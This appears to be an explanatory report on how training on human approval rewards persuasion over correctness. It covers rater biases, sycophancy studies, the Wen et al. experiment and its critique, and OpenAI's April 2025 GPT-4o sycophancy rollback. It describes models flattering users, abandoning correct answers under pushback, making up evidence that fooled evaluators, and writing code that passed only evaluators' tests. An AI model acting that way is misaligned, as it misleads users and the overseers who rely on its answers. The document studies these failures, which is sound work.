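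The six-country results suggest that removing a chatbot's name and emojis would make it seem slightly less human without changing how much people trust it. To prevent misplaced trust, developers would probably do better to change what makes an assistant seem competent, such as confident wording and long explanations. Swoopes and colleagues found that showing ten answers instead of one did not measurably change how human the system seemed.

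Proposals for companion and mental health chatbots go further. Bakir and McStay, whose work Ferrario and colleagues summarise, recommend the following for companion services, with children particularly in mind:

- a disclosure suited to the user's age at the start of every interaction
- limits on the length of sessions, also according to age
- measures of well-being in place of measures of engagement
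- automatic detection of over-attachment, with a person reviewing the cases it finds

For mental health chatbots, Teixeira proposes an emergency button that connects the user to a human professional, along with periodic reviews and ethics committees. Manzini and colleagues want developers to test for emotional dependence before release and to monitor users' conversations afterwards.

Unlike changes in wording, session limits and emergency buttons can protect a user whatever she believes about the chatbot's mind. But a session limit could cut off a lonely teenager in the middle of a crisis, and software that looks for over-attachment has to read intimate conversations. Ferrario and colleagues found that the works they reviewed mostly propose such measures without testing them.

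## When training on approval rewards persuasion

Confident or friendly wording affects both users and the raters whose choices train the model. If a rater can't check an answer, she has to judge it by how it reads. When confidence, length or agreement improves her opinion of wrong answers as well as right ones, the reward model learns to score those features highly. Reinforcement learning then makes them more common, so the model could become more convincing without becoming more correct.

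Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and raters approve 80 percent of the right answers and 45 percent of the wrong ones. They approve 62.5 percent overall. The model could raise this to 72.5 percent by getting about 79 percent of its answers right. It could also keep getting half of them wrong but make the wrong ones convincing enough that raters approve 65 percent of them. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will tend to favour whichever is easier to learn.

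### Confident answers and hidden errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate answers from 1 to 5 by any standard they liked, while another group marked specific errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because they take more work to notice than a refusal does.

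The researchers then told models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. They also checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers admit that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

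Hosking and colleagues have weaker evidence about training. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. But it differed from them in many other ways, and they call the result preliminary.

Stiennon and colleagues' raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to its trainers' preference for longer answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on a reward fitted to Stack Exchange votes wrote longer answers of lower quality. Longer explanations also make users more confident in an answer without helping them judge it.

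### The penalty on doubt

Zhou and colleagues gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by a short opening such as "I think it's" instead of a full answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and those that expressed doubt scored −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and doubtful openings implies that a rater would choose the plain one 99.7 percent of the time.

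The raters' actual choices were much less lopsided. In the datasets behind that reward model, they chose text that expressed doubt 9 percent less often than plain statements. Perhaps the reward model exaggerated their dislike of doubt, or scored the openings strangely because they contained no answer. The raters were biased against doubt, but they did not prefer emphatic certainty to plain statements.

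A bias against expressions of doubt is enough to make a model sound confident, because players in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game accepted plain answers about as often as emphatic ones. Confidently wrong answers also hurt players' later choices. Players who saw five of them early on chose correctly in 86 percent of later rounds, even though the assistant's wording had become reliable by then, compared with 98 percent for players who first saw five correct answers with needless hedges.

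Zhou and colleagues also compared three models from the GPT-3 family. The base model and the supervised one expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF model expressed certainty more often. This fits the raters' bias, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the models.

### Calibration before and after tuning

A model's probabilities can become overconfident too. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report compared the base and tuned models on multiple-choice exam questions. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, while the tuned model's matched less well.

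The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests one way this can happen. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and A is right in 60 percent of such cases. If the reward model scores A one point higher and β is 0.5, the best policy multiplies A's odds by 7.4, which raises its probability to 0.92, even though A is still right only 60 percent of the time. The new probability combines how likely A is to be true with how much the reward favours it.

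GPT-4 is an old model, and developers may tune models differently today. Tuning also doesn't have to erase a model's information about its own accuracy. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the probabilities that tuned models such as GPT-3.5 assigned to their answers were still a useful guide to which answers were right.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user at the cost of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions when challenged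 like this. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so agreeing with the user made a false answer more likely to be chosen, but being false made it less likely.

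Sharma and colleagues then used 266 popular misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The test was severe because they had used a similar reward model to pick each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts.

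Optimizing for this reward had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's wishes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two kinds of sycophancy decreased, including repeating mistakes. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence on amplification as mostly observational and says it is often unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

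### When agreement is right

Raters should prefer an answer that agrees with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They compared the answers people chose with those people rejected in three datasets, one of which, Community Alignment, has annotators from five countries.

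| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equal | Chosen answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's human comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The researchers conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and appears mostly where agreement is appropriate. Anthropic's data partly support this. The gap between the first and last columns was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. The Chatbot Arena data fit the conclusion poorly, because the gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims was 23.4 points, the largest the researchers list for any dataset. In Community Alignment, the gap for these claims was slightly negative.

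A reward model could also learn to favour agreement in general, even if raters choose sensibly. If users in the data are usually right, raters will usually choose responses that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention this risk, but they did not train any models on the human comparisons, so they can't say how often it happens.

### A test on evaluators short of time

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model with 7 billion weights chose between two possible answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a different model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could measure correctness separately from approval.

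They trained two versions of the story model with PPO, one using a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other using a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because a pilot study had shown that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

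They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per question, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

| | Stories, reward from judgements of arguments | Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
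|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. In the first column, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. They took at least as long over the later answers, so they had not become lazier.

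Before RLHF, the story model often made up irrelevant evidence or switched partway from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more plausible. In answering a question about academic publishing, it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator accepted the answer because of them. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests.

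### Objections to the test

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the software had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the story model. By GPT-4o's judgement, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the stories. Because the story model could not find the right answer and the reward model could not have recognised it, the story model could earn more reward only by arguing better.

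Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, written reasoning and the full story for both models. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. With the same newer model but shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story probably explains most of the gain. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, so the 28 percent of answers that were still wrong may also have become more convincing.

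The critics found smaller problems in the programming task. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from the original researchers, the critics add that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

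The original researchers reply that many companies also shorten long texts to save computation, and that they hid the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long documents either. The second point is fair, but the 2024 paper mentioned neither the shortening nor the hiding, and presented the set-up as ordinary RLHF. The story results are best read as evidence about situations in which the model can't find the right answer and the reward can't detect a wrong one. Such situations are not rare, since they can arise whenever a user asks about something that the model never learned and the rater can't look up.

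### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered this problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

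Some made-up numbers show how adding a reward can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.3 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.86 to 0.66. If the scores stay the same but each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. This trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it was likely to miss a tendency to please people too much. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong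 decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials go well, and to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction in users' feedback.

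OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements of how much each change contributed. According to *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who worked on InstructGPT before leaving OpenAI, welcomed the explanation but thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products. They distinguish this from training on the judgements of paid raters, who have less reason to enjoy flattery.

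### Warmth and flattery since then

Users may not notice flattery, or may like it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. If users generally respond this way, their ratings will tend to reward sycophancy, and surveys of their trust won't reveal it.

Flattery may also change how people behave. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, who report that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and encouraged them to depend on it. If a chatbot tells someone that she did nothing wrong in a quarrel with her sister, she has less reason to apologise and more reason to consult the chatbot again.

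Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showed in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary. This can happen even if nobody intends the model to flatter. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, a warmer manner slightly raised people's trust. A company that trains its assistant to be warm could therefore lead users to trust it slightly more while making it less reliable.

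Some newer models are rarely sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models messages in which an invented user made a doubtful or false claim and pressed for agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent, with some Claude models close to zero. On average, models agreed inappropriately 34.2 percent of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 percent when the user seemed open to it.

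The range of these figures shows that training a chat assistant doesn't have to make it heavily sycophantic. The figures don't show a trend over time, because earlier studies used different tests. They also don't estimate how often models flatter real users, since the test messages were designed to provoke flattery. The newest models tested were Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have since announced newer ones.

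Inappropriate agreement also rose, by 7 points on average, when the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the invented user just before the message. All 14 models showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised users more ways to personalise ChatGPT. Letting users choose a blunter personality might reduce flattery, but giving the model a description of their views could increase it.

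### Better raters and checkable answers

Developers could give raters more time, sources to check against and clearer instructions. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues suggests this could help a lot, because the reward model was much more useful once it was given the story. But if a rater spends 15 minutes on each comparison instead of three, the same budget pays for only a fifth as many comparisons. Developers also can't train the millions of people who press thumbs-up.

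For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead of a human rater. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on true correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. But in their programming task, the model became more misleading because the program that determined the reward ran only the two easiest tests.

### Written principles

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, but the written principle alone did not prevent the model from flattering users. OpenAI had no dedicated test for sycophancy, and users' ratings rewarded it.

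Principles can also encourage flattery by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a model agree inappropriately. For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a rubric that emphasised it and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 percent for the others. The difference was small but in the same direction for all 20 values. For 20 values chosen at random, the direction varied, so a rubric's particular wording matters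 more than whether it names something kind.

A principle can also reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored, the reward model consistently picked less sycophantic answers. A developer can try this without collecting new comparisons.

### Teaching users how training works

The remaining option is to educate users. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play the part of a language model in training. Participants predict the next token, then imitate demonstrations, then choose between two acceptable answers according to a reward model. Their score changes after every choice.

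The researchers randomly assigned people to this tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Everyone then interacted with a persuasive chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended certain hotels. The analysis covered 274 people.

People who did the tutorial had 42 percent lower odds of being persuaded than the video group. If half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37 percent of the tutorial group would have been. The result is fragile, because it only just passed the usual test of significance (p = 0.045), and the true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 65 percent. Persuasion was also lower for the charity, where resisting isn't obviously the better choice.

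Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale after the tutorial and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the video. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because the tutorial and the video both mentioned AI's limitations. The drop in trust therefore doesn't explain why the tutorial group resisted more.

Knowledge of how training works may not explain the result either. The tutorial gave examples of manipulation, had people write persuasive messages about losing weight, and showed how a model can use emotional appeals. A lesson on persuasion that never mentioned reward models might have worked just as well. The experiment also measured whether people resisted a request, not whether they could spot a false answer. Someone who knows that raters tend to favour confident answers has good reason to check what a chatbot says about a drug's side effects, but she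 can't tell from that alone whether it is true.
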